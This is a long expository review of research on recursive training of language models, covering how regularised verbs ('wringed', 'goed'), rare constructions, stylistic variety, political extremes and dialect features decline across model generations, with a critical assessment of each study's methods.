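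Level 3 contains only one feature, the subjunctive, so a claim about that level is a claim about subjunctives. Ming Liu acknowledges this and reports a pooled correlation of 0.49 without them. Liu also scored five features outside the original list, including appositives ("Ann, a doctor") and clefts, before measuring their decline. The correlations were positive in all three models tested, from 0.16 to 0.53, but five features are too few for a significant result.

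All 32 prompts were the openings of statements, which made questions and exclamations less likely. Ming Liu accepts that the measured losses of question marks and exclamation marks are therefore upper limits, and notes that the pooled correlation rises to 0.57 when both are excluded. Some of that rise is expected, because exclamation marks are the main exception to the theory. The prompts also make the text more like an essay, and questions, dialogue and asides are less common in essays regardless of their depth. Ming Liu replies that the pattern also appears in models whose pretraining data included many other kinds of writing. But all the models received the same prompts, so this does not rule out a shift in genre.

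The passive counts come from a pattern search that recognizes regular participles ("was painted") but not irregular ones ("was written"), and it finds only about 31% of passives. A shift from regular to irregular participles could therefore look like a loss of passives. Four annotators checked the detectors by hand. Average accuracy across all features, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.72 at generation 0 and 0.68 at generation 10, so Ming Liu concludes that the detectors did not deteriorate enough to create the trend. Without passives and subjunctives, the two features with the least accurate detectors, the pooled correlation is 0.52. These checks support the general claim about depth more than the figure for passives, because a stable average over 17 features can hide a change in one of them. A full parser would also find the irregular participles, and counting the two kinds separately would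 show whether the passive itself is disappearing.

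## Irregular verbs and constructions that depend on context

In the GPT-2 series, irregular past tenses such as "wrote" became 52% rarer while regular ones became 80% more common. Ming Liu attributes this to structural depth. A simpler explanation, from research on human language, is that learners find regular forms easier. Even a preference too weak to notice in one learner can reshape a language when each learner learns from the previous one.

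### Iterated learning

In *iterated learning*, someone acquires a behaviour by observing another person who acquired it the same way. Children learn language this way, and models in recursive training learn from text this way. Smith, Kirby and colleagues (2024) drew the connection in *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, a letter to *Nature*.

The main mathematical result comes from *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007), which models a series of learners who each learn from the one before. Each learner has a *prior*, a set of expectations about which languages are likely, and combines it with the sentences they hear. If every learner then picks a language at random in proportion to its resulting probability, the series eventually produces each language as often as the prior alone would. Neither the first speaker's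 language nor the amount of data each learner receives changes this outcome. If learners always pick the most probable language instead, the amount of data does affect the outcome.

Their case with two languages also works for two forms of one verb. Let a be the chance that a learner who hears "wrung" ends up saying "wringed", and b the chance of the opposite change. Then

long-run share of "wringed" = a / (a + b)

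With invented values of 10% for a, the chance that a learner changes "wrung" to "wringed", and 2% for b, the chance of the reverse change, the long-run share of "wringed" is 83%. The gap between the probability of "wringed" and that value is multiplied by 1 − a − b, or 0.88, each generation, so a series that starts with "wrung" has a 60% chance of using "wringed" after ten generations. The regular form becomes more common even though each learner passes on the form it heard at least 90% of the time.

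Rare irregular forms should go first because learners see only a sample of the language, which researchers call the *bottleneck*. A learner who never hears the past tense of "wring" has to guess it, and will probably add "-ed". Suppose each learner hears "wrung" twice on average. A given learner then has a 14% chance of never hearing it, and the chance that some learner in ten generations misses it and switches to "wringed" is 77%. For a form that each learner hears five times on average, the ten-generation chance is 6.5%. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, describes a model of regular and irregular forms in which less data per learner led to more regularity, however weak the learners' preference for regular forms was.

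This differs from neutral drift, which also removes rare forms but has no preferred direction. According to *Neutral evolution* (2011), Bayesian learners can produce neutral drift, so the disappearance of a variant does not prove that learners disliked it. The same kind of form prevailing across many verbs is better evidence of a preference. In Kirby's drawing example, each person copied a picture and passed the copy to the next person. The copies changed but remained as complex as the original when the picture stayed in view, and became steadily simpler when people had to draw from memory.

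English verbs have mostly changed in the predicted direction. *Quantifying the evolutionary dynamics of language* (Lieberman, Michel and colleagues, 2007) followed 177 verbs that were irregular in Old English, of which 145 were still irregular in Middle English and 98 are today. A verb's half-life, the time in which half of all verbs with similar frequency become regular, grows with the square root of its frequency, so a verb that is 100 times rarer regularises ten times as fast. Under neutral drift, a word's lifetime depends more steeply on its frequency, growing almost in proportion to it. *Internal and External Dynamics in Language* found verbs moving both ways in a historical corpus, with "smell" becoming more regular and "quit" less.

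### "Wringed", "swimmed" and "goed"

Dongxin Guo and colleagues tested the prediction in their ten-generation restart series with LLaMA-2 and Mistral (7 billion weights each). They repeated each condition with five random seeds. For English, they tracked 100 regular and 100 irregular verbs and scored the share of regular forms among them. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2 without filtering. The last column is calculated from the scores.

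| Language | Human starting text | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Fall in the share of non-regular forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 66% |
| German | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 42% |
| Turkish | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 69% |

Mistral's English score rose almost as far, to 0.84. The German test used 75 strong verbs, which change their vowel, and 75 weak ones, which add a suffix. An example of regularisation is "backte" for "buk" ("baked"). The researchers attributed the slower change in German to its richer verb system. In Turkish they instead measured whether verbs take regular suffixes and whether the suffix vowels match the stem vowels. All three languages became more regular, but the scores don't allow a close comparison of how fast they changed.

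"Wringed" replaced "wrung" by generation 3, while "went" lasted until generation 10. By then the models were also producing "swimmed", "goed" and "beed". In 94% of cases the new forms appeared where a past tense belonged, as in "She wringed the cloth and hung it on the line", so they are not random errors.

The size of the English loss is less clear. Dongxin Guo and colleagues report that irregular forms fell by 42.7%, but the scores imply a fall of 66% in their share. Both figures can be right only if the number of regular forms more than doubled. This is possible, since a model can replace an irregular form such as "wrung" with either "wringed" or a different verb, such as "squeezed". Only the first replacement is regularisation in the theory's sense. The study gives examples of regularisation but does not report how often it occurred for each verb, such as the number of times "wringed"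 appeared for every "wrung". Ming Liu's counts also lack this breakdown.

"Goed" is the most surprising result. Lieberman and colleagues place "go" among verbs that each make up between 1% and 10% of all verb use, so the starting corpus must have contained thousands of examples, too many for chance to have removed "went". The verbs also differ much more in their historical half-lives than they did in the models. The half-life is about 700 years for verbs as rare as "wring", 14,400 for "go" and 38,800 for "be", but the models produced regular forms of all three within ten generations. However, a first appearance can't be compared directly with a half-life, and "goed" may have remained very rare.

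Iterated learning does not easily explain "goed" either. Every generation in this study restarts from weights pretrained on an enormous amount of English in which people write "went". If those weights supply the prior, the series should settle on "went". Sampling at temperature 0.8 should help "went" further, because it makes the more probable form even more likely to be chosen. The researchers suggest that neural networks generally tend to favour simple patterns, but they do not show why this tendency would outweigh pretraining. They describe the match between their experiment and the theory as a correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) also cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

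The evidence that the models resemble people is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that the models' regularisation closely matches human data, with an R² of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect fit). But according to the description of the graph, 0.94 measures how well a line fits the models' own results. The evidence for a match is that the two lines have similar slopes, −8.0 for the models and −7.2 for people.

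### Clefts disappear before simple sentences

Dongxin Guo and colleagues also used a parser to count 50 constructions. They divided the constructions into four groups by frequency and measured diversity as the entropy of their relative frequencies. By generation 10, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. The parser was less accurate on rare constructions, but even under the researchers' most pessimistic assumption about its errors, the rarest quarter would have kept only 39%.

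They then grouped the constructions by type and recorded how long each one survived:

| Type | Examples | Mean survival (generations) |
|---|---|---|
| Core syntax | "Ann saw Bob"; "Ann is a doctor" | 8.7 |
| Morphological | passives; comparatives ("taller") | 6.1 |
| Context-dependent | clefts ("it was Ann who left"); left-dislocation ("that dog, I can't stand it") | 4.2 |
| Discourse | rhetorical questions; quotative inversion ("'No,' said Ann") | 3.1 |

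The constructions in the last two rows depend on context. A cleft such as "It was Ann who left" is grammatical anywhere, but it makes sense only if someone has left and the question is who. A model can produce "Ann saw Bob" by following a local pattern, but it has to fit a cleft to the preceding text. The researchers argue that language models are better at forming grammatical sentences than at using language for a purpose, and that recursive training therefore removes context-dependent constructions first.

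Constructions in the same group disappeared at very different times. Passives lasted until generation 9 and comparatives until generation 8, but the average for their group is 6.1, so other morphological constructions must have disappeared much sooner. The paper names only 25 of the 50 constructions and doesn't fully list this group. Its summary of the theory's predictions also says that syntactic constructions disappear before morphological ones, but the reverse happened.

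A more serious difficulty is that context-dependent constructions are also rarer. The researchers estimated how established each construction was from its *type frequency*, the number of different words that people use in it. The logarithm of this number had a correlation of 0.73 with survival, which accounts for about half the variation. They present the correlation as support for the order in the table, and argue that ordinary model collapse would cause a uniform decline. But ordinary collapse eliminates rare forms first, so if clefts and rhetorical questions are among them, they would disappear early whether or not they depend on context. The paper does not compare context-dependent constructions with equally rare ones that do not depend on context.

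The comparative correlative ("the more, the better") suggests what such an analysis might find. It disappeared by generation 3, as early as the rhetorical question. The researchers class it with the discourse constructions, but it depends little on the surrounding text, so its early loss is easier to explain by rarity than by context.

The definition of survival adds to the problem. A construction survives until its entropy falls below half the starting value. If p is a construction's share of all constructions counted, its own contribution to the total entropy is presumably

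−p log₂ p

A construction's contribution does not shrink in proportion to its share, p. A construction with a share of 30% has to lose 78% of that share before its contribution halves, while one with a share of 0.2% has to lose only 56%. If both declined at the same rate, the rare one would count as lost first. This may explain part of the correlation with frequency and part of the gap between the rarest and most common quarters.

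Sampling error alone cannot explain the decline of rare constructions here. A construction that occurred only 100 times among the millions of tokens in the starting corpus would typically gain or lose about 10% per generation through sampling error, so a fall by half in four generations would be very unusual, and rises would be as common as falls. Decoding that favors probable choices is a more likely cause. If a model can start a sentence in two ways, and the one that leads to a cleft has a probability of 1%, the model produces it only 0.3% of the time at temperature 0.8, and never under nucleus sampling at 0.95. Two equally likely openings would stay at 50% each. Rare constructions can therefore become rarer in every generation even if they are neither deep nor dependent on context.

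### Sentences become more systematic, then less

One property in the study, *compositional systematicity*, did not decline from the start. It is the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. "Ann handed a letter to Bob" and "The nurse passed a cup to the patient" both involve a giver, an object and a receiver, and both put them in the same order. Dongxin Guo and colleagues calculated two distances for pairs of sentences, one for meaning, based on such roles, and one for grammatical form. The score is the rank correlation between the two distances, so it is high when sentences that are close in meaning are also close in form.

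For LLaMA-2, the score rose from 0.41 in the starting text to 0.47 at generation 3, then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. Mistral's score went from 0.41 to 0.48 to 0.34. In a separate test of converting sentences into logical formulas, LLaMA-2's accuracy also rose and then fell, from 34% to 39% to 21%. A researcher who stopped at generation 3 would have concluded that recursive training improves this property.

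The proposed explanation comes from Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*. They argue that learning favours languages that are simple to describe, and communication favours languages that can express many different things. Structure such as regular word order arises from the trade-off between the two. When learners only pass a language on and never have to use it to communicate, it can degenerate until many meanings share one form. On this account, the early generations of models simplify the language in a useful way by removing exceptions. Simplification then continues, because nothing in plain recursive training rewards the ability to express distinctions. (Filtering for passages that worked well in reading tasks did keep the score high.)

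The early rise might occur only because human web text is full of inconsistencies and the first generations remove them. To test this, the researchers wrote a starting corpus with an artificial grammar that had 12 sentence patterns, only regular past tenses and a fixed position for each role, so there were few inconsistencies to remove. The score still rose from 0.52 to 0.54 at generation 3, before falling to 0.33.

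That rise of only 0.02 is about as large as the ordinary variation between runs, since scores at generation 10 ranged from 0.29 to 0.33 across the five seeds of the main experiment. The control is therefore stronger evidence against a large early drop than for a rise. The later fall is much clearer, and the two very different starting texts ended with almost the same score.

Griffiths and Kalish would predict similar endpoints for learners with the same prior, but the series had not settled by generation 10. English regularity was still rising by about 0.023 per generation between generations 7 and 10, almost as fast as at the beginning. The paper's own estimates of when the process would level off range from 17 generations to 25–30.

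### Depth, rarity or context?

The two 2026 studies agree that irregular past tenses decline, and both find early losses among questions. Ming Liu attributes both changes to the additional nested structure needed to form a question or an irregular past. Dongxin Guo and colleagues attribute the decline of irregular forms to a preference for regularity, and the loss of rhetorical questions to their rarity and dependence on context. For verbs, the preference for regularity is the better explanation, since irregular forms need no extra nesting. However, it does not hold everywhere, since irregular pasts became 18% more common in Pythia-1.4B.

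The two studies' findings on questions overlap less than they seem to, because Liu counted all question marks, while the other study reports a survival time for rhetorical questions but not for ordinary ones.

The studies compared different things, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other on frequency. Liu's correlation for frequency was only 0.225, against 0.73 in the other study, and depth still had a correlation of 0.49 with decline after controlling for frequency. Most of Liu's 17 features are common, and several are punctuation marks, whereas the 50 constructions include many that are probably much rarer. A correlation with frequency is hard to detect among items that are all fairly common. Liu also measured the rate of decline, which avoids the bias towards common items that the entropy threshold introduces.

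The results for the passive conflict more directly. In GPT-2, the passive became 56% rarer over ten generations, a larger decline than most features had. In LLaMA-2, it was one of the five constructions that lasted longest, surviving until generation 9. The depth account predicts a heavy loss, while the rarity and context accounts predict a light one, because passives are common and fit most contexts. But LLaMA-2 is more than 50 times the size of GPT-2, and the two were trained differently. Each GPT-2 generation inherited the previous one's weights, while each LLaMA-2 generation restarted from pretrained weights, which had already been trained on a vast number of human-written passives. Restarting alone could explain the difference, whichever account is correct.

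Resetting a learner can also change the direction in which a language develops. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) studied small networks that develop a language to describe coloured shapes. When both networks were reset every generation, an example of the resulting language scored 0.93 for compositionality. Without resets, it scored 0.23. A new network has to reconstruct the language from a sample, which favours systematic patterns, while an existing network can retain the patterns it has already learned. In this respect, the restart design is closer than Liu's inherit design to iterated learning in people, although the restarted model has already learned English.

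All three accounts predict that clefts disappear early, because clefts are rare, depend on context, and get Liu's highest depth score, 3. Clefts therefore can't be used to choose between the accounts. "However" is a better test because it is shallow and fairly common but makes sense only if the sentence contrasts with what came before. In GPT-2, "however" and similar connectives more than doubled. This counts against the context account, unless the models were adding "however" where there was no contrast, which can't be determined from word counts.

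### An experiment to separate them

A first step would need no new training, because the data and code for the 50 constructions are public. Linguists who do not know the results could score each construction for depth and dependence on context. A regression could then include both scores and frequency. It should use each construction's rate of decline, not the entropy threshold.

Regression would still struggle with constructions that are deep, rare and context-dependent all at once. A new experiment could include constructions that separate these properties:

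| Construction | Example | Depth | Frequency | Needs context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | "the letter that Ann wrote" | high | common | little |
| Relative clause within another | "the letter that the man who left wrote" | high | rare | little |
| "Way" construction | "Ann elbowed her way out" | low | rare | little |
| Left-dislocation | "that dog, I can't stand it" | low | rare | much |
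| Contrastive connective | "however" | low | common | much |

Relative clauses should decline faster than the "way" construction if syntactic depth matters most, and more slowly if rarity does. Comparing left-dislocation with an equally rare "way" construction would test the effect of context.

Researchers can also change frequency directly, but not depth. One version of the starting corpus could contain clefts at their natural rate and another ten times as many, in passages that call for them. If rarity caused the early loss, clefts should last much longer in the second version. Researchers would have to pretrain models from random weights on each version, because ordinary pretrained weights already reflect the natural frequencies. Testing the same constructions under both the restart and inherit designs, with the same decoding settings, would show how much of the disagreement over the passive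 comes from the design.

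## Style and range of content

*Style* is harder to measure than clefts or irregular verbs because it combines many small choices between ways of saying roughly the same thing, such as long or short sentences and plain or elevated words. A *register* is the way of writing that suits a situation, so a lawyer uses one register in a contract and another in a text message. A *genre* is a kind of text with its own conventions, such as the fairy tale or the scientific abstract. Variety in all three depends largely on differences between texts, so a corpus can lose it without any single text becoming worse.

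### Variety within a text and across a collection

Imagine two collections of stories. In the first, half the stories use only 10-word sentences and the other half only 30-word sentences. In the second, every story contains equal numbers of both. Sentence length has the same variance in both collections, but it divides differently:

total variance = average variance within texts + variance of the texts' averages

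The variation is all between stories in the first collection (100 = 0 + 100) and all within stories in the second (100 = 100 + 0). Each story in the second collection has a livelier rhythm, but the stories are all alike in this respect. A measure that pools all the sentences in a collection gives both the same score.

A character's name, for example, can seem unremarkable in one story, and a reader notices the repetition only after seeing the same name in many others. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) points out that decoding methods cannot detect this repetition because a model writes each story without access to the rest.

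Decoding can also reduce the variety of a collection without making any individual text worse. Suppose 60% of human reviews are formal and 40% are chatty, and the first word determines which kind a model writes. At temperature 0.8, the formal share rises to 62% in the first synthetic corpus. If each new model learns the current shares exactly and writes at the same temperature, 98% of reviews are formal after ten generations.

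### Some sources degrade more than others

Kovač and colleagues ran the broadest study of how the source of the human text affects recursive training. Each of their series worked as follows:

1. A base model, one that has had only pretraining, trains on 8,000 human texts from one source. This is generation 0.
2. The model writes new texts, which go into a growing pool together with fresh human texts. Each generation adds 4,000 texts, of which a fixed share is synthetic.
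3. The researchers pick one of four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights and fine-tune it on 4,000 texts drawn from the pool.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until generation 19.

On a general collection of tweets, the output hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. Quality and semantic diversity fell more at an eighth, and still more at a quarter. The losses levelled off at about a half, so series with more synthetic text than that ended up with similar scores.

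For Wikipedia paragraphs, by contrast, the losses were largest at intermediate shares of synthetic text. Kovač and colleagues suggest that models learn more readily from text that resembles what they already tend to write. If so, a model trained on a roughly even mixture might learn mostly from the synthetic half, which contains less text than a purely synthetic corpus. They tested the idea with a toy model that learns a distribution of whole numbers and is biased toward even ones. It reproduced the dip in diversity at intermediate shares, but only when the "human" data contained no even numbers. The explanation is therefore possible, but the test doesn't establish that it accounts for the Wikipedia results.

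The study's quality scores need some caution because they partly measure register. A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored each text from 0 to 100 and was told to give the top score to posts on complex topics with "advanced vocabulary, phrasing, and style". Even a good tweet can't score well on that scale if its topic and language are ordinary, and a series that drifted from casual to formal writing could appear to improve.

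### Which properties of the source matter

To find out why sources differ, Kovač and colleagues divided four of their data sets into 200 clusters each. They ran two series on each cluster, 1,600 in all, with synthetic text making up an eighth of the added text in one and a quarter in the other. They then used regression to relate six properties of the human text to the losses after 20 generations.

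Lexical diversity was the most consistent predictor. It was significant in 11 of 18 regressions, always with greater losses in sources that had more varied wording. Higher-quality sources tended to lose less, and longer texts tended to lose more. Sources with more varied meanings also lost less quality in several regressions. (The paper describes its lexical measure as self-BLEU, which rises when texts overlap more. Its name for the variable, "diversity_selfbleu", suggests that the researchers reversed the scale, as their conclusion requires.)

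The finding about lexical diversity fits the earlier evidence on rare words, since a source with a wide vocabulary has more words to lose. But the regressions measured losses in quality and semantic diversity, not in vocabulary. Varied wording may just be harder for small models to imitate.

Regressions like these also can't establish causes, but the researchers tested quality more directly by sorting texts into four quality levels and running a separate series on each. The best tweets showed large losses only when a quarter of the added text was synthetic, while tweets of middling quality showed them at an eighth. The worst tweets hardly declined, probably because they had little quality to lose. On Reddit posts, however, the quality of the source made no strong difference, so high-quality text doesn't always protect against decline.

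### Does one register spread into another?

Real models train on many sources at once, so the style of Reddit might spread into encyclopedia articles. Kovač and colleagues tested for this with 200 mixed data sets, each made of one cluster of tweets, one of Reddit posts and one of Wikipedia paragraphs. In every generation, the model wrote equal numbers of all three in response to separate instructions. They then checked whether the properties of each source predicted losses in the others.

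The analysis tested 36 possible effects within a source and 72 between sources. Of these, 18 effects within a source were significant, but only three between sources were. Chance alone would make three or four of the 72 significant at the usual 5% threshold. This is good evidence that the losses in one source depend little on the human text in another.

The study did not show that the three registers stayed distinct, because it did not measure the distance between them. Tweets and Wikipedia paragraphs could decline for separate reasons and still grow more alike. The instructions also specified the kind of text to write, and a model trained on a corpus without such labels might keep registers apart less well.

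### Political lean

Kovač and colleagues also tracked the political content of tweets by US senators. They prepared five starting sets, ranging from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing, and had the 70-billion-weight Llama model rate the generated tweets from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right).

Tweets at both political extremes became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the shares of moderate left-wing and right-wing tweets stayed about the same. The models still produced text about politics, but less of it expressed strong positions. This is a loss from the tails of the distribution of opinions rather than of words.

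Series whose average lean started far to the left or right became more moderate. Those that started slightly left moved further left, and those that started slightly right ended up on the left.

A pull towards one shared score could produce all three results. As an invented example, suppose every series moves halfway towards 45, just left of the neutral 50. A series that starts at 20 ends at 32.5, so its bias shrinks. One that starts at 48 ends at 46.5, so its bias grows, and one that starts at 52 ends at 48.5, so its bias reverses. Iterated learning would predict a shared score like this if the models have similar priors.

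But whether a small bias grows or reverses depends on where the rating model places the centre. If its scores were a few points too low, the position slightly left of centre where the tweets seem to end up could actually be neutral. The decline of extreme tweets depends much less on where the centre is.

### Convergence on a template

The most visible example of convergence is the sample abstract from Yanzhu Guo and colleagues, in which a habit of the genre, ending with a link to code or data, became a template. The human and generation 1 versions have no links, the generation 3 version has three, and the generation 5 version has five.

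The decoding settings could make such a habit spread quickly. These abstracts were generated with nucleus sampling at 0.5, which always selects a token if its probability is at least 50%. Suppose 55% of abstracts continue with a sentence about code at a certain point, and that sentence always starts with the same token. A model that has learned this probability will write about code in every abstract. Yanzhu Guo and colleagues acknowledge that one example cannot show a loss of variety across a collection.

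In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han (2026) had eight base models with 1 to 3 billion weights write texts for a shared pool, then trained all eight on the pool, starting from their original weights each time. Over five generations, the 20 most common function words (such as "the", "of" and "and") fell from 211 to 78 per 1,000 words, and average word length rose from 6.2 to 7.3 characters. No model started repeating itself, and the type-token ratio of the first 100 words rose from 0.89 to 0.97.

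These texts did not read well. One from generation 5 contains the sequence "grateful thankful held adopted possessed required needed necessary optimal physical".

The cause was the decoding recipe, which included a repetition penalty and a frequency penalty. The frequency penalty lowers a token's score further each time the model uses it, so it most affects function words, which a text repeats most. When Yangze Liu and Han reran the loop without either penalty, function words rose instead, from 302 to 339 per 1,000 over four generations, and the models began to repeat themselves.

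This result makes it more likely that the repetition penalty also raised the type-token ratio in Ming Liu's GPT-2 series, in which discourse markers and hedges increased. However, the eight models in that series also had a second penalty.

### Did the eight models become more alike?

Whether the models appear to converge depends on the encoder, the program that turns texts into embeddings. Yangze Liu and Han averaged the embeddings of each model's texts and measured the distance between the eight averages. With an encoder designed to compare the meanings of sentences, the distance fell by about four fifths over five generations. With another encoder, it rose slightly. With both encoders, the models moved in nearly the same direction.

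This is the closest available measurement of differences between authors under recursive training, although the authors are models. It covers only each model's average style, so it can't distinguish a model that writes every text in one style from a model that writes in many styles with the same average.

When Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the other seven models ended up further from its style than when all eight contributed equally. Phi-2's large share mainly slowed the change in style, leaving the whole group about two and a half generations behind the group with equal shares. Phi-2 changed slowly in this role, so it kept filling the pool with text in an earlier style. A large provider could therefore slow a change of style without imposing its own. The result may not hold for models that inherit weights, because restarting the models in this experiment prevented the provider's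 influence from building up.

### One model's style is only a starting point

No published experiment appears to have tracked humour, emotional tone or differences between human authors through recursive training. Kovač and colleagues measured how positive their human texts were, but only to predict losses in other properties. Several studies examine these or related properties in single models, which shows the starting point for recursive training.

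Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had four versions of OLMo, a model with 32 billion weights, continue human short stories. The first was the base model. The others had gone through successive stages of *post-training*, which turns a base model into an assistant using example answers, human preferences and tasks with checkable solutions. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the results were:

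| | Human continuations | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model's text was more emotional than the human writers' and varied far more in style, while the final model's text was flatter on every measure. Differences between sources also nearly vanished. On a scale where zero means identical distributions of style, human stories from different sources were up to 0.61 apart, while the final model's continuations were at most 0.01 apart.

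A single model may look uniform beside thousands of writers simply because it is one model, so Li and colleagues compared five continuations of the same opening by the same model. After the later stages of post-training, these varied only about 40% as much as the base model's did, which suggests that post-training did narrow the model's output.

If every generation halved the variance of style in the text it learned from, about 3% would be left after five generations. If every generation instead returned to the same level, half would be left however long the series continued. A single round of writing fits both possibilities equally well, so it does not establish a sequence of losses. The recursive experiments described in this section do not show which pattern assistants would follow, because they used base models, and OLMo's base model started with far more variety than its assistant version.

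Other single-model studies also find strong preferences. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) gave models all the stories written so far and asked them for one as different as possible. The new stories still resembled other models' stories much more than human ones. This narrowness is not universal, since some of the models in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) very closely reproduced the style of the human text they were continuing.

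Repeated rewriting differs from recursive training because no model learns from the results. In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025), models alternately imitated and disguised an author's style, working each time from the previous version. The imitations became less accurate over the rounds. When the models had no background information about the author, the texts took on machine-like traits after two rounds, according to an AI detector. Those texts lost the author's style, but the models' weights did not change, so the models could still imitate the author as well as before if given the original.

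## Dialects and smaller languages

A dialect differs from the standard language in grammar, vocabulary and often spelling, and its speakers use these features together. In African American English (AAE), for example, people can write "my sister keep calling" where Standard English requires "keeps". Most of these features have a standard equivalent that is far more common in training data, so a model can replace them without changing the meaning.

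This makes dialects likely to disappear early, but that is more a prediction than a measured result. No published experiment appears to have tracked a named dialect, a smaller language or *code-switching* (alternating between languages within a conversation) through recursive training. Most of the evidence comes from text that has passed through a model only once.

### The same meaning in the standard form

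Replacing "my sister keep calling" with "my sister keeps calling" removes a dialect feature but leaves the message intact, whereas losing the word "heron" makes it hard for a corpus to mention herons. The replacement also barely changes most measures of variety. Both "keep" and "keeps" are common words, so rare-word coverage stays the same, and the two sentences should have similar embeddings.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 2% of a corpus is in a dialect and that each generation renders a tenth of the dialect text in the standard form. The dialect's share after k generations is then

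2% × 0.9ᵏ

which gives 1.2% after five generations and 0.7% after ten. Unlike neutral drift, this loss is no slower in a larger corpus, because the model converts the same proportion however much dialect text there is.

A model may also standardise single features instead of whole texts. If passages start with five dialect features each, and every feature has a 10% chance of being standardised per generation, about 35% of the features remain after ten generations, but only about 0.5% of the passages still have all five. The result would be mostly standard text with an occasional dialect form. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (Zaghouani, 2026) calls this gradual substitution "prestige drift". The paper reports no experiments but gives examples from Arabic. Changing the Gulf Arabic spelling "chinna" to the conventional "kinna", for instance, keeps the word but loses the information about how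 people pronounce it.

The links between features could also protect a dialect. After several AAE features, a model should assign a higher probability to others, much as it does to "beans" after "spill the". How much this helps depends on how closely the model's output matches the dialect of the text it is continuing.

### Chat models reply in the standard language

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, tested whether a model's replies change with the variety a request is written in. They wrote each of 287 requests in Standard American English and six other varieties, then compared the replies to the seven versions with one another, ignoring any wording the model had copied from the request. Their score is 1 if the replies differ as much as the versions do, and 0 if they do not differ at all.

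When it continued a user's text, the base version of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 scored only 0.022 for African American English (AAE) and 0.171 for British spelling. Fine-tuning on example answers brought the AAE score close to zero and the British score down to 0.120. Training the model to prefer one of two answers then reduced the British score to 0.058. So the links between features did little to preserve AAE even before this model became an assistant.

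The model could still write AAE when Kou and colleagues explicitly asked for it, producing the dialect's features at 57% of their rate in authentic text. Such requests don't always work. *DialectLLM* (2026), which describes a method for generating conversations in nine dialects, reports that models often fall back on Standard American English. Each model in a series trains on the previous model's default output, so only restarting from pretrained weights could preserve the ability to write AAE.

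Preference training may also favour some varieties over others. After adjusting for how likely each reply already was, Kou and colleagues found that it favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) in all ten model series. However, they added this test after registering their plans, and their planned analysis gave a clear result in only two of the ten. Five deployed chatbots partly answered Nigerian Pidgin in Pidgin, with scores from 0.12 to 0.50, so low prestige does not always lead to a standard reply.

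Adding dialect pairs to the preference data helped models match the user's dialect only when those pairs made up a third of the data, and the models then also inserted dialect features into replies to Standard English users. Pairs that penalised both this error and the failure to match a user's dialect worked better in a test on a model with 1 billion weights.

### Reducing or reshaping a language

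Languages were losing words and forms long before language models existed. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2026) argues that natural change reshapes linguistic diversity, while current language models tend to reduce it. People dropped "Roentgenogram" in favour of "X-ray", but they also keep inventing words, and one estimate from digitised books is that English gains about 8,500 a year. People also have a reason to keep a dialect, because they use language to show which group they belong to. Models have no such reason, and they favour forms that are already frequent. Printing and spell-checkers also favoured standard forms, but the texts they were used on were still written by people.

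Part of this contrast comes from the conditions, not the learners. People in a society have new things to name and need to understand each other, while neither is true of a closed series of models. Kirby and colleagues argued that human languages can also degenerate when people only pass them on and never use them to communicate. Vanmassenhove cites a closer comparison, in which Kouwenhoven and colleagues had people and models develop artificial languages. The models' languages were less varied, but the difference shrank when people and models worked together.

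Connectives and hedges became more common in Ming Liu's GPT-2 series, so "reduce" is also too simple a description of the recursive experiments. But those are standard forms, and their growth does not help preserve a dialect. Vanmassenhove acknowledges that other researchers might see the flattening of language as useful standardisation. That disagreement is about whether the loss matters and doesn't settle how fast it would happen.

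### What translation systems do to rarer forms

Much of Vanmassenhove's evidence about particular forms comes from machine translation. For Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, the researchers trained three kinds of system on about 1.5 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament for each language pair. The systems then translated the same source sentences they had trained on, which should have been the easiest possible test. The French word for "president" appeared in these forms:

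| Form | Human text | Phrase-based system | LSTM network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| président (masculine singular) | 93,774 | 99,367 | 95,272 | 92,946 |
| présidents (masculine plural) | 2,029 | 2,019 | 2,039 | 1,952 |
| présidente (feminine singular) | 1,490 | 496 | 291 | 617 |
| présidentes (feminine plural) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Présidents" and "présidente" were about equally common in the human text. "Présidents" hardly changed in frequency, while "présidente" became 59% to 80% rarer, so rarity cannot be the main reason for the decline. The English source shows whether there is one president or several, but usually not whether the president is a woman. The systems therefore often have to choose between "présidente" and "président", which is 63 times as common, and they tend to choose the more common form. A dialect feature likewise competes with a more common form whenever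 the context does not clearly call for it.

Vocabulary shrank as well. The type-token ratio for French fell by 31% with the transformer, the best of the three systems, and by 48% with the LSTM. The study concludes that languages with richer word forms are affected more, but the type-token ratios give only weak support for this because the other two systems had similar drops in English. The ratio for English also fell by 48% with the LSTM, and with the phrase-based system it fell by 40%, compared with 41% for French.

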